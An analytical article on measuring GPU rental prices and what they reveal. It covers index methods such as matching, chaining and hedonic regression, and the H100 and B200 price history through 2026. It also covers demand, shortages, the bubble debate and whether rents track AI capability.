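The simplest remedy for composition effects is a matched-model comparison, which measures price changes only for items on sale at both dates. For each item, divide the new price by the old one to get a ratio r. The index change is the geometric mean of the ratios:

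Change = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n) − 1

In the example of five neoclouds, the cheapest one sells out and the other four keep their prices the same. The ratio of new price to old price is 1 for each of those four, so the matched change is zero, even though the median rises 10%.

GetDeploying's broadest figure, an annual rise of 26%, is based on a fixed set of 21 GPU models. An expensive new chip therefore can't raise the average simply by arriving, which makes the 26% better evidence of a general price rise than AIMultiple's 157%. But the offers for each model can still change. If each model's price is a median across whichever sellers list it, the V100's 48% jump would add about 2.3 percentage points to a simple average of the 21 models.

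A stricter comparison would also match each seller and machine. Sarı does this for interruptible discounts by comparing the interruptible and regular prices from the same provider for the same model in the same month. In November, the typical discount was about 46% for both the newest and middle groups and about 60% for the oldest. The same matching would work for price changes over time, although far fewer listings could be matched across two years than within one month.

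Chaining deals with that loss of pairs. The publisher calculates a matched price change for each month and multiplies these changes together, so a new chip can enter the index from its second month. With chaining, the B300 would have affected AIMultiple's group only when its price changed, not when it first appeared.

However, a chained index can miss price changes that happen while a seller isn't listed. The table continues the example of five neoclouds. Only seller A, the cheapest, changes its listing or price.

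| Month | Seller A | Median | Matched with month 1 | Chained monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charges $2.20 | $3.00 | – | – |
| 2 | Sells out and delists | $3.30 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Returns at $2.80 | $3.00 | +4.9% | 0% |
| 4 | Cuts its price to $2.20 | $3.00 | 0% | −4.7% |

By month 3, seller A has raised its price by 27%, but the median is back where it started. The chained index also misses the increase because seller A had no price in month 2. It then records seller A's cut in month 4 and ends 4.7% below its starting point, although every price is back to its month 1 level. If this pattern repeated, the error would grow each time.

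A neocloud that sells out has a good reason to raise its price when it lists GPUs again. A chained index that compares each month only with the previous one could miss that increase, and so underestimate price rises in a tight market. Comparing each month with several earlier months would capture many of these increases, but would make the calculation more complicated.

Matching also doesn't remove the effect of a large price change by one seller that stays in the index. SemiAnalysis's hourly H100 composite fell 16%, from an average of $3.34 in the second quarter of 2025 to $2.79 in July. The midpoint of its range for one-year contracts fell only about 5%, from $1.95 to $1.85. AWS had cut its on-demand price by about 44% in June, and the composite gives hyperscalers extra weight, so a good part of the 16% drop may have come from AWS alone.

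### Putting a price on features

Matching fails altogether when a new product replaces an old one, because the two are never the same item. Economists often use hedonic regression instead. It estimates how much customers pay for each feature of a product, and then how much prices changed after allowing for those features. A simple version for GPU rentals is:

ln(price) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + dₜ + error

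Each x is a feature, such as the amount of memory or whether the machine has a fast network, and each b is the estimated value of that feature. The constant a sets the base level. The term dₜ is the general price level in month t. If dₜ rises by 0.05 from October to November, the price of a machine with the same features has risen by e^0.05 − 1, or about 5.1%.

A rough calculation with Sarı's medians shows how this works. The H200 has essentially the same processor as the H100, but its memory is faster and 76% larger. It costs 18% more, at $4.61 an hour compared with $3.92. If prices kept rising with memory at the same proportional rate, the B200, with 192 GB, would cost about $5.04 an hour. Its actual median is $7.99, which is 59% more.

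The extra 59% could reflect the B200's faster arithmetic, a shortage of B200s, or differences between the clouds that sell them. Separating these explanations with a regression would be hard, because there are only a few kinds of chip and newer ones tend to be better in every respect. Adding thousands of listings for the same chips wouldn't help much.

The value of a feature can change while the hardware stays the same, which is a problem for a regression as well as for Silicon Data's network premium. According to the unofficial guide to Silicon Data's figures, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, the rental price of a B200 rose by 24% in March 2026 while the H100's barely moved. This could show up in the regression as a general price rise or as an increase in the value of the B200's features, depending on how often the estimates were updated.

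Researchers have had more success with ordinary cloud computing, which offers many more combinations of processors, memory and storage. In *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, Byrne, Corrado and Sichel built hedonic indices for computing, database and storage services from the posted prices of AWS, Microsoft and Google. All three indices fell, and from the start of 2014 they fell at double-digit annual rates.

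From 2009 to the end of 2016, the price of processing fell by about half, or about 8% a year, and that of storage by 70–80%, according to a summary of an earlier version in Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing*. Customers remained interested as prices fell. Web services revenue grew by 70% in 2015 and 55% in 2016, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud* (2018).

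A hedonic index can fall even when no provider cuts a price. If a cloud launches a machine that is 20% faster and charges the same as for the old one, the list price stays flat, but the index can fall because customers get more for their money. But the index only captures the improvement if the measured features do. Two machines with the same number of processors and the same memory can still run at different speeds.

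Weights matter for all cloud prices, not just GPU prices. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the largest clouds have the most influence on prices, in its account of quality adjustment for the producer price index, which tracks the prices American businesses receive. In 2018, AWS had 47.8% of the market for rented computing infrastructure and Google had 4.0%, so weighting by market share would give AWS about 12 times as much influence as Google.

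Weighting sellers by size also reduces composition effects, since small sellers could come and go without moving the index much. GPU Markets, a small price tracker, describes a rough version in its *Methodology*. Its experimental companion series gives a weight of 3 to sellers with more than 10,000 GPUs, 2 to those with at least 1,000 and 1 to smaller ones. This doesn't require the precise figures that sellers keep private, but it gives a seller with 20,000 GPUs only three times the weight of one with 500.

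### From the H100 to the B200

A B200 costs about twice as much per hour as an H100 in both Sarı's and Silicon Data's figures, but it also does more work in that hour, so it may not cost more per unit of work.

The calculations below use Sarı's November medians. Nvidia lists the H100 at about 0.99 quadrillion operations per second and the B200 at about 2.25 quadrillion, for a kind of 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. The token figures are invented. They assume that an H100 serves 10 million tokens an hour and a B200 serves either 15 million or 30 million.

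| What the customer pays for | H100 | B200 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU-hour | $3.92 | $7.99 | +104% |
| One GB of memory for an hour | 4.9 cents | 4.2 cents | −15% |
| A quadrillion operations per second, for an hour | $3.96 | $3.55 | −10% |
| A million tokens, B200 1.5 times as fast | 39 cents | 53 cents | +36% |
| A million tokens, B200 3 times as fast | 39 cents | 27 cents | −32% |

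At these rental prices, the B200 is cheaper per token only if it serves at least 2.04 times as many tokens as the H100. It might do so for a large model that fully uses its memory and speed, but not for a small model that leaves much of the chip idle.

The choice of price source matters almost as much as the unit. At SemiAnalysis's composite prices from spring 2026, $3.68 for the B200 and $2.82 for the H100, the B200 is 43% cheaper per unit of arithmetic. At AWS's advance-reservation prices, $12.36 and $5.19, it is 5% more expensive. Combining a B200 price from one source with an H100 price from another could distort the comparison even more.

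A shift towards newer chips can also raise the average rent while lowering the cost of arithmetic. Suppose a company rents 100 H100s at $3.92 per GPU-hour and then replaces half of them with B200s at $7.99. Although neither chip's price has changed, the company's average rent rises by 52%, to nearly $6, and it pays 7% less for each unit of arithmetic.

Nvidia's *Which cloud provider has the best GPU pricing for AI workloads?* (2026) argues that customers should compare the cost per token instead of the hourly rate. It gives a cost as low as two cents per million tokens for a B200 running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. At Sarı's price of $7.99 an hour, a B200 would have to serve about 400 million tokens an hour to reach that cost, and at SemiAnalysis's $3.68, it would have to serve 184 million. Nvidia has an obvious interest in moving attention away from the hourly price of its most expensive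 chips. Still, its argument is reasonable if customers measure throughput on their own workload, because they ultimately care about the cost per token.

An experiment with database queries shows how much the workload matters. In *Terabyte-Scale Analytics in the Blink of an Eye*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a standard set of 22 queries on a terabyte of data. The whole set took 0.53 seconds on 40 H100s spread over five machines, and 1.06 seconds on eight MI300Xs in a single machine.

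The H100s finished in half the time but used 21.2 GPU-seconds in total, compared with 8.5 for the MI300Xs. At Sarı's prices, the H100 run would cost about 2.3 cents and the MI300X run about 0.7 cents. The MI300X is therefore 70% cheaper for this job, though it is 26% cheaper per hour.

This doesn't mean that one MI300X is generally worth more than two H100s. A machine with eight MI300Xs has 1.5 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold all the data, whereas one with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes. Wu and colleagues were also testing how fast the queries could run, not how cheaply, and fewer H100s might have done the job for less. For training a language model, two H100s could be worth more than one MI300X.

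Identical chips don't always do the same amount of work, and The Next Web reports that Silicon Data is developing a product, SiliconMark, to measure the difference. A quality adjustment based only on the chip's name would miss this. *Cloud GPU Pricing, Performance & Provider Comparison* (Dilmegani and Sarı, 2026) therefore ties each figure for work per dollar to a particular workload and configuration.

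### When the history changes

Index publishers sometimes revise past values. AI CERTS's *Cloud Computing Gets Transparent With Silicon Data GPU Index* reports that Silicon Data updated its method on 3 December 2025 and restated several months of its H100 index. This is weak evidence, because AI CERTS sells professional certifications and the article promotes one of them. The article doesn't give the size of the revisions or the reason for them.

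A small restatement can reverse a trend. Suppose a forecaster recorded an H100 price of $2.50 for March, and the publisher later restated it as $2.30. If the June price is $2.36, prices rose by almost 3% from the restated figure, but a forecaster still using the old figure would calculate a fall of 6%. This mistake is easy to make because both March figures came from the same publisher under the same name.

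GPU Markets has a good system for avoiding this. It labels each daily price provisional for 24 hours, then final. If it later finds a serious mistake, such as counting one seller twice for a week, it labels the corrected price revised, keeps the original beside it and announces the change. It also asks people who cite a price to say which version they used.

Readers can mistake a renamed series for a second index that agrees perfectly with the first. SemiAnalysis has published one H100 series both as the "Spot Selected Index" and as the Spot-Contract Composite Index. Both tables have the same 16 values, from $6.62 for the second half of 2023 to $2.80 for March 2026.

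"Selected" is probably the older name, since its table stops a month earlier. The newer name refers to contracts, and SemiAnalysis now includes its contract survey in the H100 index. Adding the survey at the renaming and recalculating the history should have changed at least some of the old values, but they stayed the same. So either the survey was already part of the index, or SemiAnalysis applied the new method only from around April 2026. In the second case, a change in the index between March and May 2026 could come partly from the new method rather than the market.

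## Does a rising rental price mean rising demand for compute?

Even a perfect index of H100 rents could rise for two different reasons. Customers might want more GPU-hours, or sellers might have fewer to offer. Economists call the difficulty of telling these apart the identification problem. A price alone can't solve it, but a price and a quantity together sometimes can:

| | More GPU-hours rented | Fewer GPU-hours rented |
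|---|---|---|
| Price rises | Demand rose | Supply fell |
| Price falls | Supply rose | Demand fell |

Each cell lists only the change that must have happened, and the other side of the market may have changed too. Data centres keep adding chips, so total GPU-hours rarely fall and the first column usually applies. A lasting rise in rental prices while capacity is growing therefore means demand grew. A fall in prices is much weaker evidence about demand, because demand may still have grown, but more slowly than supply.

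This holds for the market as a whole, but in one part of it, such as one-year H100 contracts, the number of GPUs on offer can shrink while total capacity grows.

Supply also responds slowly to prices. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. So new capacity often reflects what buyers expected a year or more earlier, and a large addition can lower rental prices even while demand is rising.

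### The H100 from 2023 to 2026

These are some of the main dates in SemiAnalysis's history of H100 rents:

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $4.44 | $3.45 | $2.15–2.45 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
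| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

From late 2023 to October 2025, the composite fell 57% and the midpoint of the one-year range fell 43%.

In October 2024, partway through this decline, Cheah declared in *$2 H100s* that the GPU rental bubble had burst. H100s had rented for more than $8 an hour in 2023, but by August 2024 customers could win small amounts of H100 time at auction for $1 to $2 an hour. Cheah gave several reasons. Start-ups with reservations of three to five years were reselling time they no longer needed. Many smaller companies had stopped training models from scratch and were adapting open ones such as Llama 3, so they usually needed four machines or fewer instead of 16 or more. H100s ordered during the 2023 shortage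 were also arriving, some after delays of six months or longer.

The fall from $8 to $2 exaggerates the drop in prices, because the $8 was for scarce capacity at the peak of the market and the $2 was for a few days on a small cluster. The price of one-year contracts fell by only about 23% between late 2023 and the third quarter of 2024.

Cheah advised against buying new H100s. He estimated that an owner who spent $50,000 per GPU and rented it out around the clock needed a starting rate of $2.85 an hour to beat the stock market, and would lose money below $1.65. This was good advice for about a year, as the price of one-year contracts fell to around $1.70 an hour. But by March 2026, the contract price was 18% higher than when Cheah wrote.

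*GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reported on 10 December 2025 that H100 rents had fallen 64%, and attributed the fall to supply catching up with demand. But on-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026. Crosley also dated the $8 peak to late 2024, when SemiAnalysis's composite was already below $4.

Ornn's H100 rental price reached $3.28 on 7 September 2026, up 22% in a month, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell chips were reportedly renting H100s instead.

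That rise may not have lasted. In mid-October, EconoTimes quoted an index of completed rentals at $2.74, up 4.6% from 30 days before, which puts it at about $2.62 in mid-September. If that index was Ornn's, as seems plausible, it had fallen by a fifth in nine days. A monthly rise of 22% in such a volatile series is weak evidence of a lasting change in demand.

### How much demand grew while prices fell

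A simple demand curve gives a rough idea of how much demand grew between 2023 and 2026:

Q = A × P^(−e)

Q is the number of GPU-hours customers rent and P is the price. The elasticity e is roughly the percentage by which Q rises when the price falls by 1%. A is the strength of demand, or how much customers would rent at a fixed price. Rearranging gives A = Q × P^e, so the change in demand between two dates is:

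A₂/A₁ = (Q₂/Q₁) × (P₂/P₁)^e

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If quantity grew at that rate, it rose about ninefold over the roughly 2.4 years from late 2023 to March 2026. The composite price fell from $6.62 to $2.80 over the same period. At an elasticity of 1, demand therefore grew by a factor of 9 × (2.80 ÷ 6.62), or about 3.8, even though the price fell by more than half.

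The answer depends on the elasticity, the price series and the growth in capacity. The table shows how many times demand grew under different assumptions:

| Elasticity | Capacity up 9 times, composite price | Capacity up 9 times, one-year contract price | Capacity up 4 times, composite price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 0.7 |

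With the composite price, demand fell only if the elasticity was above about 2.55 for ninefold growth or about 1.6 for fourfold growth.

There seems to be no good public estimate of the elasticity for GPU rents. The nearest evidence comes from what businesses pay for AI models. A Chinese news report, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), gives figures from Ramp, which handles expenses for tens of thousands of American businesses. In the month to mid-November 2026, the average price these businesses paid per token fell 11% and their usage rose 27%.

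If nothing else had changed, that would imply an elasticity of about 2. But businesses would probably have used more AI in November than in October even at the same price, so the true figure is likely to be lower. This estimate is also for tokens, not GPU-hours. SemiAnalysis describes demand for tokens as fairly inelastic for now, which would make the upper rows of the table more relevant.

The ninefold growth in capacity is also a rough figure, because Epoch AI's 2.5 is the growth in new chips, while customers rent from the whole stock. The stock probably grew at least as fast, because older chips were a small part of the total and sales had surged in 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew about sixfold.

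Epoch AI counts capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could perform as many 8-bit operations per second. The figures in its *AI Chip Sales* cover chips ready for installation, which may not be running yet. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and about 16 million were operating.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they use much of it themselves rather than renting it out. The rental market could therefore have grown more slowly than total capacity, which is why the table includes a fourfold column.

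The price is also for one type of chip, the H100, while the quantity covers all types. Blackwell chips often cost less per unit of computing than H100s, so the average price of computing probably fell by more than the H100 price did. If the average fell by a further 20%, the 3.8 in the table would become 3.0.

Demand very probably rose over the whole period, though by an uncertain amount. It probably also rose during the supposed collapse of 2024. By the third quarter of that year, capacity had grown about 2.2 times since late 2023 and the composite price had fallen by a third. If the price elasticity of demand was 1, this implies that demand rose about 50%.

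### A flat price during a shortage

From October 2025 to March 2026, SemiAnalysis's composite index slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. Over the same five months, the midpoint for one-year contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, and on-demand H100s sold out, but someone watching only the composite would have seen little change.

Because neoclouds seldom change their on-demand prices, a rise in demand first raises utilisation, the share of a provider's GPUs that customers rent. According to SemiAnalysis, a provider raises its price only when all its GPUs are rented and it expects them to stay that way. Until then it rations them, usually by serving whoever comes first.

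Suppose a neocloud has 1,000 H100s and charges $3 an hour:

| Month | GPUs customers want at $3 | GPUs rented | Utilisation | Posted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 700 | 700 | 70% | $3.00 |
| January | 950 | 950 | 95% | $3.00 |
| March | 1,400 | 1,000 | 100% | $3.00 |

Demand has doubled, but the posted price hasn't changed. To bring March demand down to 1,000 GPUs, the neocloud would have to charge $4.20 if the elasticity is 1, or $5.88 if it is 0.5.

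Posted prices can lag behind the market. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices* (Scott, 2026) reports that Nebius announced increases of 17% to 21% in its on-demand rates for four Nvidia GPU models, all from 1 October 2026. On Ornn's index, B300 rents peaked about two weeks later and had fallen 24% by 23 November. Someone using Nebius's prices to track demand would see a jump on 1 October, when the rise in B300 rents was close to its end.

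SemiAnalysis considers utilisation, not price, the best frequent indicator of demand for on-demand GPUs. In the example, utilisation shows the growth from October to January that the price doesn't. But it can't show further growth once the provider is full, since it would be 100% whether customers wanted 1,000 GPUs or 2,000. It can also overstate demand if customers keep machines they aren't using. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that customers were refusing to give up on-demand GPUs even after price increases.

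Once providers sell out, the length of the queue is a more useful sign of demand than the price. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

Contract prices also kept moving when on-demand prices could not, because each new contract is negotiated separately. The composite stayed flat, which suggests that the contract survey had little or no weight in it at the time. At a weight of 20%, the 65-cent rise in one-year contract prices alone would have raised the composite by 13 cents.

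### Why rents rose in early 2026

Capacity was still growing while contract prices rose, so demand must have grown faster than supply. If capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year, it rose about 46% in those five months. With one-year prices up 38%, that would mean demand doubled if the elasticity was 1, or rose 72% if it was 0.5. If delays had held capacity growth to 20%, demand would still have risen by about two-thirds at an elasticity of 1.

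The most direct evidence of higher demand comes from outside the GPU market, in what people pay for AI services that run on GPUs. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later, largely because of Claude Code. SemiAnalysis also cites demand for AI agents that work in teams for long periods, and for image and video generators such as Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedance.

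Higher memory prices probably made the shortage worse, because they led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters. SemiAnalysis put contract prices for two common kinds of memory at four to five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost. But an H100 already in a data centre doesn't cost more to run when memory prices rise, so higher memory prices raise its rent only if they reduce the number of new chips competing with it.

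Epoch AI's sales figures don't show a clear drop in new chips. Growth may have slowed somewhat since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. But these figures can't rule out data centre delays, because a chip waiting in a warehouse still counts as delivered.

The big AI laboratories also renewed contracts on old H100 and H200 clusters, so those GPUs never came back onto the market. Renewals like these can raise the price for everyone else a lot. Suppose laboratories hold 800 of a market's 1,000 H100s on long contracts, other customers share the remaining 200, and the contracts on 100 of the laboratories' GPUs expire. The other customers have 300 GPUs to share if the laboratories let those 100 go, but only 200 if the laboratories renew. At an elasticity of 1, the open-market price is 50% higher if they renew, although the decision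 affects only a tenth of all the GPUs.

Hoarding is harder to measure. A company that fears a shortage may rent GPUs before it needs them, which adds to the shortage. By December 2026, some AI start-ups were reselling capacity, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) adds that one of them earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business and that much of the spare capacity sat idle between training runs. The spare capacity could reflect hoarding, or companies may have just overestimated how much computing they would need. The reports come from brokers, who earn money on resales.

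Better data could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Agents and media | Tokens served and revenue from users rise along with GPU-hours |
| Dearer memory and delayed clusters | Operators bring less capacity online than they had planned |
| Laboratories renewing contracts | A larger share of expiring contracts ends in renewal |
| Hoarding | GPUs sit idle for more of the hours that customers pay for |

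The first explanation has the strongest support so far. Renewals and delayed clusters probably amplified the rise, and there is too little evidence to say how much hoarding added to it.

Customers' invoices would help, because they show both the price and the hours used. YipitData's *July 2026 - Compute Market Update* (2026) uses records of more than $20 billion a year in cloud spending. The firm found that the price customers paid per GPU-hour had risen steadily at AWS and Azure since mid-2025, to just under $1.50 at Azure. That is far below the usual H100 rental price, so the average probably includes many older chips. Some of the increase could come from customers moving to newer chips.

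Much of this account of the shortage depends on SemiAnalysis, whose price data and deal-making are worth more when GPUs are scarce. But other evidence also suggests a shortage. AWS raised reservation prices by 15% in January, and researchers tried for six days to get an interruptible B200 without success. SemiAnalysis was also quick to report falling rents later in the year, which is evidence against a simple bias towards reporting scarcity.

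### Falling rents in November 2026

By late November, Ornn's B200 price had dropped 9% from its peak earlier in the month, to $9.07, and its H200 price had dropped 16%, to $6.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply".

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its AI data centres, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which SpaceX was offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's current price.

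Supply explains at least part of the decline. New American rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which could free those chips for other customers. JPMorgan had forecast in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. A cloud provider that expects this increase has a good reason to rent out its old chips before the new ones arrive.

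Demand may have weakened too. According to 马 (2026, *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象*), SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for worldwide spending on AI chips in 2028 from $1.04 trillion to $758 billion. SemiAnalysis cited weaker demand and tighter financing, among other reasons, but did not predict a steep fall in the need for computing.

The demand formula can't show whether demand fell over such a short period. B300 rents fell 24% in about 40 days. Steady growth of 2.5 times a year would add about 11% to capacity in that time, so demand would have fallen 16% if the elasticity is 1 and stayed the same if it is 0.37. Capacity also arrives in large batches, such as those 50,000 H200s, so steady growth is a poor assumption over a few weeks.

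Prices also seem to have moved in opposite directions in different parts of the market. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). In December, the investor Gavin Baker said that companies looking for 1,024 or more GPUs still couldn't find enough, even when they offered more than November's prices (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise*, 2026).

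Musk rents out GPUs and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia, so neither is neutral. But if they are right, an index made up mostly of small rentals could fall while demand for training clusters was still rising.

### Do rising rents rule out a bubble?

High rents for old chips are stronger evidence against the narrow claim that chips lose their value quickly than against the claim that AI is in a bubble, though some people treat them as proof that it is not. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that large technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to such doubts in 2026 by calling Nvidia's chips durable, productive assets in high demand from renters.

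Rents do matter for that dispute. An H100 rented at $1.70 an hour earns at most about $44,700 in three years, which is less than Cheah's figure of $50,000 for its cost, before electricity. At $2.35 an hour, it earns up to about $61,800. SemiAnalysis also found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. These rents and renewals contradict any forecast that H100s would be nearly worthless by 2026.

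A bubble in the wider sense means investors have paid more for AI companies and data centres than their eventual profits will justify. Rising rents are poor evidence against that, because a bubble would also produce them. According to Cheah, start-ups paid more than $8 an hour in 2023 partly because they needed a finished model to raise their next round of funding. Those rents reflected investors' enthusiasm as well as customers' needs, and many of the start-ups later had no use for the GPUs.

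Suppose rents rise in 80% of sound booms and in 60% of bubbles that haven't burst yet. Someone who thought the two equally likely should then raise their estimate of the chance of a sound boom from 50% to 57% when rents rise.

Investors also fund both the AI laboratories that rent GPUs and the data centres that supply them. Funding for laboratories raises rents by letting them rent more GPUs, while funding for data centres eventually lowers rents by adding capacity. On the supply side, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of five large technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Rents could therefore rise simply because funding reached the laboratories faster than the data centres, whether or not either investment was wise.

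If investors stopped funding AI laboratories, the effect on rents would depend on how much of the demand that funding supports. Suppose laboratories account for half of rental demand and pay for 40% of their computing with investors' money. If they lost that money and cut their computing by 40%, total demand would fall by 20%. With capacity unchanged, rents would fall by 20% if the price elasticity of demand were 1, or by 36% if it were 0.5.

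Many smaller neoclouds borrow against their GPUs, so falling rents could then reduce how much they can borrow. Lenders were already more cautious in November, when CoreWeave's bonds fell to a record low and server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise's finance arm said it would not lend to specialist AI cloud start-ups.

Spending by the people and businesses that use AI is a better test of demand than rents, and for most of autumn 2026 rents rose quickly while spending by Ramp's customers barely grew. Their spending on tokens rose 42% in July, but only 1.5% in August and September combined and 1.65% in October. Ornn's B200 price was 48% higher in late November than in late August, even after its recent fall. Ramp's customers are only part of the market, however, and their spending picked up again in November.

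## Do rental prices reveal how capable AI is becoming?

There is a reasonable argument for treating GPU rents as a sign of AI progress. A better model can earn more from each GPU hour, so companies running it can pay more for that hour, and competition between them raises rents. If the argument holds, rising rents would show that AI is becoming more useful, perhaps before company accounts did.

### Is an H100 worth more than it used to be?

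The best-known version of this argument comes from Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, in a March 2026 interview titled *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Patel compares two ways of valuing an old chip, by what newer chips offer for the money and by what the old chip can earn. Under the first, an H100 worth $2 an hour in 2024 would be worth about $1 once Blackwell chips were plentiful, and 70 cents once Rubin chips were. Patel thinks earnings now decide the price, because companies can't get as many new chips as they want.

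In Patel's example, an H100 produces more tokens per hour with GPT-5.4 than it did with GPT-4, because the newer model uses fewer parameters for each token. The tokens are also worth more, because the model is better. Patel estimates that the largest possible market for GPT-4's tokens is between a few billion and tens of billions of dollars, and that the market for GPT-5.4's is probably more than $100 billion. He concludes that an H100 is worth more than it was three years earlier.

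GPU rents have not risen in step with AI capability, even if better models plausibly make the chips more valuable. In SemiAnalysis's price history, the midpoint for one-year H100 contracts was 21% lower in March 2026 than in the second half of 2023, although models improved enormously in between. Contract rents fell 43% in the two years to October 2025 while models kept improving, so using rents to measure capability would have wrongly suggested that AI was getting worse.

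Patel's argument fits the later recovery much better. He had seen AI laboratories sign two- to three-year H100 deals at up to $2.40 an hour, when the chip costs about $1.40 an hour to deploy over five years. The laboratories would probably not have paid that much for old chips unless they expected to earn it back.

### $250,000 a year for one chip

In July 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel (no relation), took the idea further. He argued that if an H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, based on what engineers earn. That was 15 times the rental price at the time.

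Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, $250,000 is about $28.50 an hour. That is 15 times $1.90, roughly the hourly price of one-year contracts in early 2026, but only about 11 times the July level of an H100 index, $2.53.

In another respect, the figure is cautious, because an engineer works around 2,000 hours a year while a GPU can run all 8,760. Running all year at an engineer's speed, the H100 would do the work of more than four engineers, worth over $1 million at the same hourly pay.

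The calculation is a forecast about AI that doesn't exist yet, and it can't be used in reverse to infer AI's capability from rental prices. A rent of $2.53 is 9% of $28.50, but that doesn't mean today's AI is 9% as good as an engineer.

The forecast also confuses the value of a chip's work with the chip's price, as a reader pointed out in reply to Dwarkesh. An engineer's output might be worth $250,000, but the chip's owner, the AI laboratory and the laboratory's customers would divide that sum. If several laboratories offered equally good AI engineers, competition would pass most of the gain to customers.

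The value itself would also fall as AI engineers became common. At $250,000 each, the 16 million or so H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would earn $4 trillion a year, at least three times the highest estimate the CFTC cites for the services of all AI hardware in place at that time. The demand curve from the previous section gives an idea of how far the value might fall. Suppose AI increased the amount of engineering work tenfold:

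| Elasticity of demand for engineering | Value of one engineer's annual output | Same amount per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $2.85 |
| 2 | $79,000 | $9.02 |
| 3 | $116,000 | $13.25 |

Dwarkesh expects the value to hold up. He compares AI workers to skilled immigrants, who most economists think don't lower wages in the long run. Some of his readers replied that immigrants arrive gradually and spend their wages, whereas a company could copy an AI worker a million times in a day. Cheap engineering would surely create demand for software that nobody would pay for now, but nobody knows how much demand. So if AI engineers reached human level, the rent for an H100 could be close to today's or several times higher.

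### The price Google pays SpaceX

Some buyers already pay far more than the indices suggest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, gives the size and price of SpaceX's two largest rental deals. Wccftech gives a lower number of GPUs for Anthropic. Dividing each monthly payment by 730 hours and the number of GPUs gives an hourly rate:

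| Customer | GPUs | Monthly payment | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 110,000 | $920 million | $11.46 |
| Anthropic, higher GPU count | 325,000 | $1.25 billion | $5.27 |
| Anthropic, lower GPU count | 220,000 | $1.25 billion | $7.78 |

The Anthropic rate is hard to interpret, because the two GPU counts differ by almost a third and the chips include H100s and H200s as well as GB200s. The Google rate is more useful, because Google gets GB200s and GB300s, and Dwarkesh estimated that it was paying about twice the market price for them. According to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*, the fee also covers central processors, memory and other components, but the price of an ordinary rental does too.

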